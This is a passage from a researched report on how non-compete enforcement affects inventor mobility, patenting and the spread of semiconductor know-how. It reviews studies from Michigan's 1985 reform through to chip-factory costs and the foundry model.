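Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying a change in the law. They compare what happened in the state that changed its law with what happened over the same years in states that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. Lasting differences between the states, such as their climate or universities, then matter much less.

The best-known case is Michigan, where a ban on non-competes ended in 1985 when legislators replaced the state's competition law with one that left the ban out, apparently by accident. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patents to track inventors' job changes. They found that inventors changed jobs less often once the ban ended, after allowing for changes in the car industry that dominated Michigan's economy.

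In the raw figures, inventor mobility in Michigan rose from 7.18 to 8.98 percent after the reform. In the comparison states, which the study treated as not enforcing non-competes, it rose from 7.95 to 10.80 percent. If Michigan's rate had risen by the same number of percentage points, it would have reached about 10.0 percent. The reform therefore coincided with a shortfall of about one percentage point, or roughly a tenth of the moves that would otherwise have taken place.

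In a detailed critique of this research, legal scholars Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman calculate that the shortfall came to only 100 to 200 moves a year. They also point out that the 1985 law preserved the old rules for existing obligations, and that Michigan courts refused to enforce non-competes signed before the reform. Employers had to get new signatures, so the effect should have grown slowly as new agreements spread. Marx and colleagues instead found that it was strong for several years and then weakened.

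That is a serious objection. One possible reply is that many engineers didn't know about the clause and believed their old agreements now bound them, but the patent records can't show what they believed. Barnett and Sichelman also argue that most of the comparison states did enforce non-competes. This criticism is less serious, because a before-and-after comparison mainly needs states whose law stayed the same, even if their law was never like Michigan's.

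*Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) reports that the same reform made technical professionals in Michigan more likely to switch to another industry than similar workers in other states, and that those who switched earned less. The lower pay suggests that their skills were worth less in their new jobs. This is roughly what one would expect if non-competes kept people from joining competitors but allowed them to work elsewhere. A count of all job changes would miss that less of these workers' know-how could be useful to their new employers.

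According to Johnson and colleagues, later research on Michigan found that more inventors left the state after the reform. If some of them joined competitors elsewhere, Michigan lost their know-how and their old employers still failed to keep it from rivals.

### Court rulings across the states

Other events in Michigan around 1985 could have affected the result. Johnson and colleagues reduced this risk by studying every state from 1991 to 2014, a period with 73 changes in the law. Their index combines scores for seven features of each state's law, such as which business interests an employer may protect and whether a judge may rewrite an invalid clause.

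Courts made about 90 percent of those changes. In 2002, for example, a judge in Virginia ruled that letting someone keep a job was not enough compensation for a non-compete signed after the job had begun. Because rulings like this arise from disputes between particular employers and employees, they are less likely than new statutes to be a response to how well the state's technology companies are doing.

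The main analysis compared 15 states that changed their law with 11 that never did, following each of the 15 from four years before its first change to ten years after. The average change was only 0.08 on an index from 0 to 1, yet where the law became stricter by that amount, patenting fell by about 16 percent. This figure gives more weight to patents that later patents cite often. The fall grew over the ten years, and estimates for individual states were negative in 10 of the 15.

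Among publicly traded companies, an average-sized increase in the enforcement of non-competes raised research and development spending, relative to assets, by about 10 percent. This supports the traditional argument for non-competes, that companies invest more when competitors can't easily get the results by hiring their employees. But the same companies' patents fell by about 27 percent.

Patents reveal an inventor's job change only if the inventor files one before it and another after it. If a stricter non-compete law reduces patenting, mobility will therefore appear to fall even if people change jobs as often as before. To measure this false effect, Johnson and colleagues simulated job changes for the inventors, with a fixed chance of 8 percent a year regardless of the law, and counted only those that fell between two real patents. The simulated moves also appeared to decline, by about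 two-thirds as much as the real ones. After subtracting the false effect, the researchers estimated that an average-sized tightening of the law reduced inventors' moves by 3.5 percent.

That result just misses the usual 5 percent significance level (p = 0.055). Census records of job changes among all workers in innovative industries gave an estimate of about the same size that easily met it. Together, the two estimates are good evidence that stricter enforcement slightly reduces movement. The correction also raises doubts about older studies that counted moves in patents without a similar adjustment.

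It is harder to show that the drop in job mobility caused the drop in patents. Johnson and colleagues compared 19 fields of technology and found that patents fell most where mobility fell most. This would be expected if lower mobility reduced patenting, but they acknowledge that a third factor could have reduced both. Patenting fell by about 16 percent and moves by only 3.5 percent, so either each lost move greatly reduced patenting or much of the decline had another cause. Start-ups may explain part of the difference. Openings of new establishments in innovative industries fell by 3.1 percent, the jobs they created fell by 7 percent, and patenting by start-ups fell about twice as much as patenting by other companies.

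The study's test of whether know-how spreads is the part most relevant to the Silicon Valley precedent, but also the weakest. If stricter enforcement of non-competes keeps know-how from spreading, it should especially reduce inventions that build on other companies' work. Johnson and colleagues therefore separated patents that cited at least one other American company from those that didn't. Their estimates imply that an average-sized increase in enforcement reduces patents with such citations by about 12 percent and those without by 4 percent.

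Over the full ten years, however, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Over the first five years it was larger, but still significant only at the 10 percent level (p = 0.072). The evidence therefore suggests, but does not firmly establish, that non-competes slow the spread of know-how. It also relies on citations, which are an imperfect measure of that spread.

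The main estimates exclude California. Its law changed slightly in 1998, when a court confirmed that judges could not rewrite invalid non-competes to make them enforceable, but patenting there was growing so fast during the dot-com boom that no other state was a fair comparison. Including California and two other excluded states made the estimated effect larger, if anything. Still, the best study of non-competes and innovation mostly measures what happens when an ordinary state makes its law a little stricter or looser. It provides much less evidence about the difference between enforcing non-competes and banning them, which the Silicon Valley precedent depends on.

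### The case against a ban

Barnett and Sichelman published their critique in 2020, before this study appeared. They argue that the evidence can't settle whether non-competes help or hurt innovation in general, so courts should keep enforcing reasonable ones case by case, as most states do.

They argue that know-how moved between companies in Massachusetts much as it did in California. They cite an interview study of 22 computer companies in the state between 1965 and 1975, which found that half of the companies' products came from technology transferred directly from the founders' or engineers' previous employers. Accounts from the early 1980s likewise describe engineers leaving large Route 128 companies to start new ones. These accounts conflict with Saxenian's description of such moves as almost unheard of in the district, but they fit the survey of the 1990s, which found no detectable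 difference between Massachusetts and California.

Barnett and Sichelman also question the assumption behind Gilson's collective-action argument, that nearly all employers will restrain their staff wherever the law allows it. In a 2014 survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 35 percent of people in computer and mathematical jobs had signed a non-compete. Barnett and Sichelman infer from such figures that employers choose carefully when to use non-competes. But surveys of chief executives and other top managers found rates of 70 to 84 percent, and about 70 percent of venture investments in one sample involved founders who had signed one. Non-competes thus seem most common among the people best placed to start or lead a competitor, and Gilson's argument depends on their being common in that group.

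Barnett and Sichelman's most damaging criticism is about how researchers measured the law. Several well-known studies relied on a list that classified each state as enforcing non-competes or not. Barnett and Sichelman checked the list against court decisions and found that most of the states listed as non-enforcing did enforce reasonable agreements. Montana, for example, has a statute descended from California's, but its courts upheld non-competes. Different scales of enforcement strictness also agreed poorly, with correlations between three of them ranging from 0.42 to 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

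Such errors don't always change the result. Olav Sorenson, who helped create the original list, repeated his analysis of biotechnology start-ups with a better scale and with only California and North Dakota counted as non-enforcing. The results were about the same or stronger. But the analysis still had another weakness, because much of the effect came from California, which differs from other states in many ways besides its law.

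Barnett and Sichelman also object that patents are a misleading measure of innovation here. A company that can't stop its engineers from leaving has more reason to patent its inventions, since it can no longer rely on secrecy. Patents might therefore rise after a ban on non-competes even if the number of inventions didn't.

Johnson and colleagues tried to answer several of these objections. Their index draws on court decisions as well as statutes, and they follow the same states over time. They also tested whether companies were replacing patents with secrecy. Makers of drugs and medical devices patent nearly everything they discover, because competitors can easily work out how a product is made. Patents fell in those industries too, although that estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. Stricter enforcement barely changed the share of listed companies that reported having valuable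 trade secrets. Controlling for changes in trade secret law made little difference to the main result.

Stricter non-compete laws appear to have reduced patenting in the country as a whole, rather than just pushing innovators to states with looser laws. A comparison of technologies instead of states showed that nationwide patenting grew more slowly in fields that happened to be concentrated in states whose laws later became stricter. The estimates imply that an average-sized tightening in every state would reduce patenting in a typical field by about 23 percent. This is larger than the effect of the same change within a single state, which suggests that fewer inventions in one state led to fewer in others.

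These results answer much of the criticism that the link between weaker enforcement and patenting might not be real. They are a weaker answer to the argument that a ban goes too far. Nobody knows how many people in each state had signed non-competes before and after each ruling, so the study measures what the law allowed, not what employers did. A court can also change the rules slightly without coming close to a ban. The working paper has not gone through peer review. One of its three authors works at the Federal Trade Commission, which has tried to ban non-competes, though the paper presents the authors' own views.

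Studies still disagree about how enforcing non-competes affects investment. Johnson and colleagues found that stricter enforcement raised spending on research but not on buildings and equipment, while an earlier study by Jessica Jeffers found the opposite. The two studies looked at different legal changes and companies, and measured companies' exposure to the law differently. The disagreement matters for chips because a chip company needs both research and factories.

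### Leads and strategies

None of these studies measures how long a company stayed ahead, and it can't be inferred from patent counts. Suppose that free movement of employees lets both a leader and its closest rival develop the next product a year earlier. Both companies will patent sooner, but the leader will be as far ahead as before. If movement helps only the rival, the lead will shrink even if the total number of patents stays the same. The lead could even grow if the leader attracts the best people from other companies.

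The finding on research spending makes the direction of the effect harder to predict. A leader that can't keep its engineers may invest less in research, and rivals could then catch up because it had slowed down, even if none of its know-how had reached them. A patent study might find less research spending at the leader and more patenting at other companies without showing which of the two ended the lead.

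There is even less research on strategies. Johnson and colleagues mention two studies of the kinds of research companies choose. One used legal changes in Texas and Florida and found that stricter enforcement of non-competes led companies to take on riskier projects. The other, on medical devices, found that stricter enforcement encouraged inventions that built on existing knowledge and discouraged those that departed from it. These findings are hard to reconcile, since departing from existing knowledge is usually riskier, but the studies used different legal changes and industries. Neither result shows whether competitors' choices became more alike.

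To test the precedent directly, a researcher would need records of when a company first made a device, when each competitor matched it, and who changed employers in between. The time between a patent and a rival's first citation of it is not a reliable substitute, because a rival may cite an invention years before it can manufacture anything similar. Fairchild's own engineers could have cited the planar process while most of their transistors were still failing.

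## How long leads lasted, and the other routes by which know-how spread

Records exist of when each company first sold a new semiconductor device, but nobody has systematically matched them with records of who changed jobs. The economist John Tilton used such dates in a 1971 book on how semiconductor technology spread between countries. McNicol (1974), in *Book Reviews*, explains that the subject matters because companies that adopt an innovation seldom repeat the whole risky and expensive process of developing it, since they can get it from the original source in various ways. He adds that Tilton says little about individual companies' decisions.

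*Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the Semiconductor Industry* (Lake, 1976) uses Tilton's list of eight major transistor innovations between 1951 and 1960, which came from five companies. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, was responsible for three and shared a fourth with Texas Instruments, which also made the first silicon transistor. General Electric, Philco and Fairchild had one each. A better type of transistor therefore appeared about once a year, and some leads ended because the product became obsolete before many competitors had copied it. For example, only two companies ever sold the 1951 grown-junction transistor in Britain, because a newer process soon replaced it.

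### Imitation in Britain

Lake used trade journals, advertisements, sellers' lists and visits to companies to date when each company first sold each of a core group of 20 innovations in Britain in commercial quantities. On average, an innovation reached Britain 1.4 years after it first went on sale anywhere. After 3.2 years, half of the companies that would ever sell it in Britain had started. The planar transistor had the most sellers, 37, and half of them had entered within about 3.6 years.

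These figures don't measure how long it took to copy a device. Lake counted exports as well as local production, so an innovator could end the 1.4-year lag itself by shipping its own product to Britain. An American competitor might also match a device at home long before trying to sell it in Britain, where the 1973 market for integrated circuits was about one-fourteenth the size of the American one.

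Companies based in Britain are a better guide to how long imitation took. Lake averaged the dates at which the first three of them introduced each major innovation. They trailed the American introduction by an average of 2.1 years for devices of the 1950s, 2.0 years for those of 1959–63 and 2.8 years for the integrated circuits of 1964–68. Lake attributes these companies' access to American know-how mainly to licences and foreign ownership. Two years was thus enough to match many new devices, even without a local supply of engineers who had worked on them.

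But British companies could match a device and still fall behind. The range of competitive products they developed from each innovation kept shrinking relative to the American range. American latecomers also offered lower prices or more sophisticated versions, so a British company that had been early could lose the market.

Lake also examined whether the companies that were early with one type of product were early with the next, using the 17 American companies most active in Britain. Those early with the older single devices were usually early with planar devices too (a correlation of 0.68), but being early with planar devices barely predicted being early with integrated circuits (0.19). With only 17 companies, neither figure is precise, but the difference suggests that technical leadership often passed to other companies when the technology changed.

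One reason is that leaders had invested heavily in the older technology. Texas Instruments, Motorola, Sylvania and Transitron were all strong in bipolar circuits, the main kind before MOS. Around 1970 they had made little progress in large-scale integration, which relied mostly on MOS. Only Texas Instruments had standard devices of this kind on sale, and it had two. General Instrument, Philco-Ford and Hughes, which had invested less in bipolar circuits, had forty between them. The newcomers may have gained from job changes, but they also gained from the old leaders' slow progress.

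### When rivals found out

Another way to measure a lead is by how long a company can keep its plans and methods secret. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American companies on how quickly this information leaked. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

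On these figures, rivals will hear about a product that takes three years to develop when the work is between a third and half done. A rival that learns what the leader is working on can then start a similar project with its own staff, so companies' strategies can become more alike even if no know-how spreads.

The survey covered many industries, so it doesn't show how fast chip companies' secrets leaked. A company can also have information about a process without being able to run it, as Fairchild's early trouble with planar yields showed. A leak time of one year is therefore closer to the minimum length of a lead than to the average.

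Rivals take longer to build on what they have learned. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) measured the most common delay before one company cited another's work, again across many industries. The delay was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. Citations are a poor record of manufacturing skill, as the patent studies showed, but the two delays can usefully be compared because they cover the same companies. The difference suggests that published science spreads faster than patented technology, although Adams and colleagues accept that other interpretations are possible.

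### What memory-chip makers learned from one another

Economists can also estimate know-how from production costs. Chip makers' costs fall with experience largely because yields rise. Lake gives a simple formula for this:

Y = e<sup>−DA</sup>

Y is the share of chips that work, D is the average number of defects per unit area, and A is the chip's area. If a chip covers half a square centimetre and the process leaves two defects per square centimetre, about 37 percent of the chips will work. Halving the number of defects raises the yield to about 61 percent, so the same wafers produce nearly two-thirds more saleable chips. By Lake's account, typical yields rose from less than 1 percent in 1960 to 40 percent in 1970 and more than 80 percent in 1975.

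In 1994 Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated how much of this learning passed between companies. They studied seven generations of dynamic random-access memory, the standard memory chip in computers, from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by about 20 percent each time a company's experience doubled. A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one.

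Rivals' production can still matter a great deal, because there is so much more of it. Suppose companies have made 10 million chips of one generation, of which the leader made 3 million and a smaller rival 1 million. If companies learned only from their own production, the leader would have three times the rival's experience, and its costs would be about 30 percent lower. If each chip made by others instead counts as a third of a chip, the leader's experience is worth 5.3 million chips (3 + 7/3) and the rival's 4 million (1 + 9/3). Learning from others then reduces the leader's cost advantage from about 30 percent to about 9 percent.

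Irwin and Klenow also found that companies learned as much from producers in other countries as from those in their own. This suggests that job changes were not the main route by which know-how spread, since engineers changed employers far more often within a district than between, say, California and Japan. They also found that experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next, which gave competitors a new chance to catch up every few years.

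These estimates have limits. Irwin and Klenow inferred costs from prices and market shares because companies don't publish what each chip costs to make. They also studied a standard product in a fairly mature industry, where tacit knowledge probably mattered less than it did at Fairchild in 1960. Other research, based on patents and interviews, has found that engineers who moved from American companies to Korea and Taiwan built on their former employers' technology and contributed significantly to those countries' progress in chips.

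### Short leads and lasting market positions

If leads in individual products lasted two or three years, one might expect the ranking of chip companies to have changed just as often. The market shares that Klepper compiled from Tilton's book and ICE's sales lists show a more mixed picture:

| Share of US semiconductor sales (%) | 1957 | 1960 | 1963 | 1966 | 1975 | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
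| Texas Instruments | 20 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 15 |
| Motorola | – | 5 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 17 |
| Transitron | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| Fairchild | – | 5 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 5 | – |
| Signetics, National, Intel and AMD together | – | – | – | – | 24 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

A dash means the sources give no share for that year. The last figure in the bottom row excludes Signetics. The figures from 1975 onward come from a different source that ranked only merchant producers, so small changes between 1966 and 1975 may not mean much.

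Texas Instruments stayed at the top of the industry for two decades partly by quickly adopting technologies that others had introduced. It held between 17 and 20 percent of the market from 1957 to 1980, while the industry replaced germanium with silicon, moved from single transistors to integrated circuits and then took up MOS. It had no technical lead that lasted through all these changes. According to Lake, the company introduced many of the most advanced products in Britain in the late 1950s and early 1960s, but once its sales were large it tended to respond to new technologies instead of starting them.

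Fairchild's share nearly halved between 1966 and 1980, as its spin-outs overtook it. Its decline fits the idea that a leader in California loses its position because its people can leave, while one in Texas keeps it, but two other companies don't fit. Transitron's share collapsed even though it was near Boston, where courts enforced non-competes. Motorola lost Hogan and his team in 1968, yet had a larger share than ever by 1985.

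Some technical leads lasted too. *The making of high-tech clusters* (Zeng 2024, preliminary draft) examines company laboratories that had patented work with either silicon or germanium before Fairchild's planar process made silicon the material for integrated circuits. The two materials had seemed close substitutes, so laboratories that had chosen silicon got a head start largely by luck. A laboratory that had chosen germanium for a field of research had about 41 percent fewer microchip-related patents in that field by 1965, which Zeng equates to a delay of about three years. The laboratories with the head start went on producing more advanced inventions and new product designs in those fields.

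A company that was repeatedly first by a year or two could stay ahead in a field of research even when rivals soon matched its individual products. This weakens the broad claim, drawn from the Silicon Valley precedent, that no company keeps a technical lead for long.

### AT&T's licences and lessons

AT&T deliberately made the largest early transfer of semiconductor know-how. Klepper writes that, under antitrust pressure, AT&T licensed its transistor patents freely, spread its know-how, and agreed to make transistors only for itself and the government. Since it could not sell transistors commercially, it had little to lose by teaching other companies how to make them.

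Many companies took the opportunity, and from 1953 to 1973 an average of 11 a year began making transistors. Silicon Valley had no producers before 1955 and never more than 8 percent of the total up to 1960, while about 40 percent were around New York in the late 1950s. British manufacturers also took licences from Bell, starting in 1952. AT&T's licences and courses could clearly shorten leads without anyone changing jobs.

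Companies often combined licences with hiring. Texas Instruments bought a licence from AT&T and then hired Gordon Teal, who had developed ways to grow crystals at Bell Labs. His group made the company's silicon transistor in 1954. Dozens of other companies could buy the same licence but did not match this result immediately, so Teal's experience probably mattered, although Texas Instruments was also ambitious enough to try.

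AT&T's policy explains less about the 1960s, when many of the important techniques came from companies whose business was selling chips. These companies also granted licences, but charged for them. Lake reports that royalties were often between 3 and 8 percent of sales, sometimes with an initial lump sum. When the agreement ended, the buyer could become an independent competitor, but the seller was often so far ahead by then that the buyer preferred to sign a new agreement.

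The British figures suggest that licences helped companies introduce new products sooner. Companies in Britain with American licences introduced new products an average of 3.3 years after the products first went on sale anywhere, compared with 4.6 years for foreign companies that only exported to Britain. When a product had more British licensees, the companies selling it also started doing so within a shorter period. But the main American companies that granted licences were, on average, slightly ahead of the companies that bought them.

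### Second sources and cross-licences

Military and commercial buyers often insisted on a second source for a chip, because a fire, a strike or poor yields at a sole supplier could leave them without a part they had designed a computer or missile around. To win the order, the original manufacturer had to help a competitor make the same chip, for example by supplying the masks or explaining the process. It gave up part of its lead in exchange for a larger market.

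In the best-known example, IBM wanted a second supplier for the Intel processor in its personal computer, so Intel agreed in 1982 to share designs with AMD. AMD then made Intel's 8086 and 80286 processors, but Intel declined to share the design of the next one, the 386, which it introduced in 1985. AMD did not release its own version until 1991, partly because the two companies were fighting in court.

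AMD was free to hire Intel's engineers throughout, because both companies had their headquarters in Silicon Valley and California law was the same for the 386 as for the earlier chips. Yet Intel's lead grew from little or nothing to more than five years when it stopped sharing its designs. The lawsuits prevent a clean comparison, but the case suggests that a second-source agreement could matter far more than the freedom to hire. It also shows how close two companies' products can become for purely commercial reasons, since AMD was making Intel's designs.

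In a cross-licence, two companies let each other use their patents. Texas Instruments and Fairchild fought over who invented the integrated circuit, and Zeng notes that the dispute made it harder for other companies to license the patents involved. The two companies reached a licensing agreement in 1966.

A cross-licence permits a company to use a technique but doesn't teach it how to make the technique work. It can therefore shorten a lead only when a patent is holding the follower back. If the problem is poor yields, the follower still has to find the know-how elsewhere. Job changes also depend partly on cross-licensing to have any effect, because an engineer who knows how to run a process is of limited use to a rival if a court can order the rival to stop using it.

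### Chips on the open market

Any competitor could buy a chip, dissolve its package and photograph the circuit under a microscope, and by the late 1960s patents alone offered little protection. According to a 1969 trade-press article cited by Lake, it had become very difficult to stop others from imitating a patented product within six months. A company that wanted a longer lead needed a secret in its process that rivals couldn't work out.

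Competitors who examined a chip could measure its area, A in the yield formula, and copy its layout, but they could not see D, the number of defects that the manufacturer's process left on each wafer, or how its engineers had reduced it. A company that copied the design exactly could still lose money on every chip because its own process left too many defects.

Reverse engineering spreads know-how without anyone changing employers, and the leader has little control over it. A copier that already had a good manufacturing process could use it to end a lead in design quickly. Copying became enough of a concern that Congress gave chip layouts their own form of legal protection in 1984. The law still allowed competitors to take chips apart for study and to use what they learned in their own original designs.

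### Advice and conference papers

Engineers can also share know-how without leaving their jobs. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) describes how an engineer with a difficult problem telephones someone at another company whom he has met at a conference. The second engineer decides how valuable the answer would be to a competitor. He keeps it to himself if it is vital to his own company's position, but helps if it is useful without being crucial and the caller seems likely to be able to return the favour.

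von Hippel's detailed evidence comes from American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. He interviewed managers at eleven companies, and ten said that they traded know-how with other producers, sometimes including direct competitors. Some had trained a competitor's workers free of charge. The exception, Quanex, which he had included because others called it unusual, believed it had nothing to learn from the rest.

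He did not study chip companies, and his preliminary interviews suggested that the practice was common among aerospace companies but rare or absent among fabricators of powdered metals. Saxenian's account of Silicon Valley makes it plausible that chip engineers traded advice too. Some of the friendships she describes probably began when the engineers worked for the same employer, so past job changes would have helped create this route.

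Such trading is unlikely to end an important lead, because engineers hold back what matters most. One minimill kept a minor rolling technique to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from it, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at an industry meeting. Companies with nothing to offer in return also get little help. Informal trading should therefore narrow the gaps between companies of similar ability on everyday problems, but help those far behind much less.

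Leading chip companies seem to have been similarly selective at conferences. Zeng finds that laboratories with a head start in microchips presented more technical details than others, especially when their company's design looked likely to become the standard. They disclosed fabrication techniques that might attract customers but limited the experimental details that would have helped direct competitors. Most of this disclosure took place at in-person meetings, so engineers who worked nearby probably gained the most. A district where companies learned from one another this way could look much like one where know-how spread through job changes.

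### How much to credit to job changes

Even without anyone changing jobs, licences, lessons, second sources, reverse engineering and informal advice could each shorten a company's lead, and together they were enough to spread most new devices within a few years. British companies adopted new devices in about two years, mainly through licences. Memory-chip makers learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones.

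Hiring was the main way for a rival to get process know-how that the leader wanted to keep. The leader decided whether to grant a licence or help a second source, and its engineers usually decided what to say on the telephone or at a conference. Competitors could take a chip apart without permission, but they learned little about how to manufacture it. The silicon-gate case is the clearest example of know-how spreading through hiring, because Intel matched Fairchild in about a year without waiting for Fairchild to offer help.

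As a rough guess, job changes shortened leads by about a year, when they would otherwise have lasted two or three. This guess comes from comparing one well-documented case with the British average, but the British companies also had a smaller market and were further from the source. The effect could have been close to zero for a simple device that competitors could buy and copy, and much larger for a difficult process that its owner refused to license.

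The effect of job changes is hard to separate from that of the other routes, because a company that expects its engineers to leave has more reason to sell a licence while the technique is still worth something. If California had enforced non-competes, Fairchild might have kept more of its engineers and also licensed its processes later, or on harder terms. Some of the spread that appears to have come through contracts may therefore have depended on the threat of departures, but there are no records that show how much.

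## Theory, and what happened when chip factories became expensive

A company that expects its engineers to leave can charge them for what they learn by paying them less while they learn it. *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000) builds an economic model on this idea. The model answers the objection that free movement of employees discourages research. But it assumes that anyone who has learned a technique can start a company and use it immediately. That was roughly true of chips in the 1960s, and it stopped being true as factories became more expensive.

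### Paying to learn

People in the model differ only in their know-how. In each period, a person can work outside the industry for a fixed wage, work as a researcher for a company in the industry, or run one. Better know-how makes production cheaper. Companies hire researchers to improve their know-how, and each researcher has a fixed chance, λ, of learning what the employer knows. A researcher who learns it can start a company with that know-how in the next period.

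Because the chance to learn is worth money, companies with better know-how can hire people for less. Let W be the wage outside the industry and w the researcher's wage. Let β be the weight people give to the next period's income, and ΔV the amount by which the employer's know-how would raise the value of the researcher's future career. People find the two jobs equally attractive when

W − w = βλΔV.

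Suppose W is $150,000 a year and ΔV is $1 million. With β at 0.9 and λ at 0.1, the values Franco and Filson use in a simulation, a researcher gives up $90,000 a year and works for $60,000. The pay cut compensates the employer in advance for the competitor it may be training.

Franco and Filson prove that under these conditions nobody could improve on the market's allocation of people to jobs, and that society gains as λ rises. Employers have no reason to restrain their staff, so the collective-action problem that Gilson described doesn't arise. Companies in this efficient market may still do less research than they would if nobody could leave, so the result is compatible with Johnson and colleagues' finding that listed companies spent more on research where non-competes were stricter.

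### Where the assumptions may fail

The most important assumption is that every company is too small to affect prices, so one more spin-out barely reduces its parent's profits. A company with a technical lead can lose much more. Suppose, with invented figures, that it earns $100 million a year while it is alone in the market, and that each company earns $30 million a year after an engineer leaves to compete with it. The engineer gains $30 million and the old employer loses $70 million, so the engineer would not accept a pay cut large enough to cover the loss. Buyers benefit from lower prices, so society may still be better off, but the leader has less reason to do the research.

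Franco and Filson also assume that job applicants can see how good each company's know-how is. They acknowledge that if applicants couldn't, wages would depend only on the average company's know-how, and the best companies wouldn't be fully compensated for what their employees learn. This is probably a problem in practice, because a company can hardly show applicants a secret process before hiring them.

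Engineers must also be able to accept the full pay cut. If ΔV in the example were $2 million instead of $1 million, the cut would be $180,000, which is more than the whole salary. Engineers would then have to pay their employer to work there, and few could afford to.

To test the model, Franco and Filson used records of companies that made hard disk drives between 1977 and 1997. Most were in California, and the industry had 40 spin-outs in that time. They measured know-how partly by how much information a company's best drives could store per square inch, relative to the best drives available. Raising this measure from 0.25 to 0.75 raised a company's yearly chance of producing a spin-out from 11 to 18 percent, while the company's size made no detectable difference. The results support the prediction that spin-outs come from more capable companies. Franco and Filson didn't test whether employees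 accept lower pay, which in the theory protects the incentive to innovate.

The founders seem to have taken knowledge of what to build next with them more easily than knowledge of how to increase storage density. Of 15 spin-outs whose parents had been among the first to sell drives of a new size, five were early with a new size, compared with 12 of the other 177 companies. But spin-outs from parents with the best storage densities tended to have shorter lives. Franco and Filson suggest that know-how about density was harder to imitate. Many of the advances in density were so slow and expensive to develop that only large, established companies succeeded with them.

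### Waiting for know-how and building with it

A simple illustrative calculation, devised for this report with invented figures, shows why the cost and time of building matter so much. It assumes that a lead lasts for the time the know-how takes to reach a rival plus the time the rival then needs to put it to use.

Suppose 30 people at the leading company know how to make a new technique work. Each year 15 percent of them leave, and half of those join rivals. An average of 2.25 people a year therefore move to rivals (30 × 0.15 × 0.5), and the first arrives after 5.3 months on average (12 / 2.25). One rival already has suitable equipment and needs 6 months to use what the newcomer knows, while another has to build a factory and needs 30 months. A one-year non-compete, if everyone obeys it, delays the first arrival by 12 months.

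| Average lead, in months | Rival needs 6 months to build | Rival needs 30 months to build |
|---|---|---|
| No non-compete | 11.3 | 35.3 |
| One-year non-compete | 23.3 | 47.3 |

The non-compete roughly doubles the lead over the quick builder but lengthens the lead over the slow builder by only a third. Doubling the rate at which people leave shortens the lead over the quick builder by about a quarter, from 11.3 to 8.7 months, but shortens the lead over the slow builder by less than a tenth, from 35.3 to 32.7 months. Even if somebody who knew everything changed jobs on the first day, the slow builder would still be 30 months behind.

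Whether the extra 12 months matter depends on how long the technique stays valuable. If something better replaces it after 18 months, the non-compete stops the quick builder from catching up in time, while the slow builder would be too late even without the non-compete.

A slow builder could also start its factory before it has the know-how. Construction would then overlap with the wait for know-how, and the lead would last about as long as the longer of the two. If construction takes 30 months, the lead would last about 30 months, whether or not the leader's staff have non-competes. By the same reasoning, a rival whose factory is already running counts as a quick builder, however much the factory cost.

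The calculation leaves out several things. One person may not be enough, as Sprague and Motorola found when they tried to make integrated circuits with experienced recruits. A rival that needs three people waits 16 months on average instead of 5.3, even if it hires everyone who leaves for a competitor, and longer if other rivals hire some of them. Rivals may also discover the technique themselves or license it, which would shorten their wait. The wait also varies by chance, and with these figures nobody would reach a rival within the first year about one time in ten.

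### From 18 companies to three

A chip factory cost about $1 million in 1965, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Regaining The Edge In U.S. Chip Manufacturing*. An essay on the industry forum SemiWiki puts the cost at about $4 million around 1970, or $31 million in 2024 money. The WTO's *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere?* gives about $200 million for an advanced factory in 1983 and well over $20 billion in the early 2020s, plus about as much again to run it for ten years. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of building a factory has risen more than 600-fold since about 1970.

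LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, argues that the $20 billion estimate is out of date and suggests $55 billion or more. That figure comes from the Terafab, a giant plant that Elon Musk plans to build in Texas, so it may not be typical.

Larger wafers were one reason for the increase. Each wafer yields more chips, which lowers the cost per chip, but larger wafers need bigger buildings and more expensive machines. Manufacturers also had to make ever smaller parts with greater precision. These changes made each transistor cheaper but raised the cost of entering the business.

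In 2001, 18 companies had factories that could make chips with the 130-nanometre process, the most advanced at the time, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, later considered which makers of leading-edge logic chips the United States should subsidise, and named three: Intel, Samsung and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Logic chips carry out computations. The centre's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* treats memory chips separately.

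Of these three companies, only Intel is a Silicon Valley spin-out, and its founders started it when a factory cost a few million dollars. California law didn't become more restrictive as factories became more expensive, and Intel's engineers could still leave for a competitor, but very few competitors had a factory that could use the most advanced process know-how. Cost was probably not the only reason so few remained, because the processes also became harder to run.

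Engineers kept founding chip companies by doing without their own factories. From the late 1980s, many new companies only designed chips and paid a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, to produce them. In the calculation above, the foundry turned a slow builder into a quick one. A founder who could design a good chip could have it made without first raising billions of dollars, but the foundry kept the manufacturing know-how.

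Even some companies with long manufacturing experience came to depend on foundries. Communications of the ACM reports that AMD was having many of its most advanced processors made at TSMC, and quotes an expert who was troubled that so much of the world's advanced capacity was in three TSMC factories in Taiwan. The chip industry thus split into design and manufacturing, and people with know-how and moderate funds could still enter the design business but not manufacturing.

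### Liang Mong-song and Samsung

Even when only a few companies could afford the factories, one engineer's change of employer may have affected which of them was ahead. Liang Mong-song, who had a doctorate from Berkeley, worked for AMD before joining TSMC in 1992. He became one of TSMC's most important researchers and was named on its patents for the FinFET, a transistor whose silicon channel stands up like a fin. This shape lets the gate surround the channel on three sides, which reduces wasted power.

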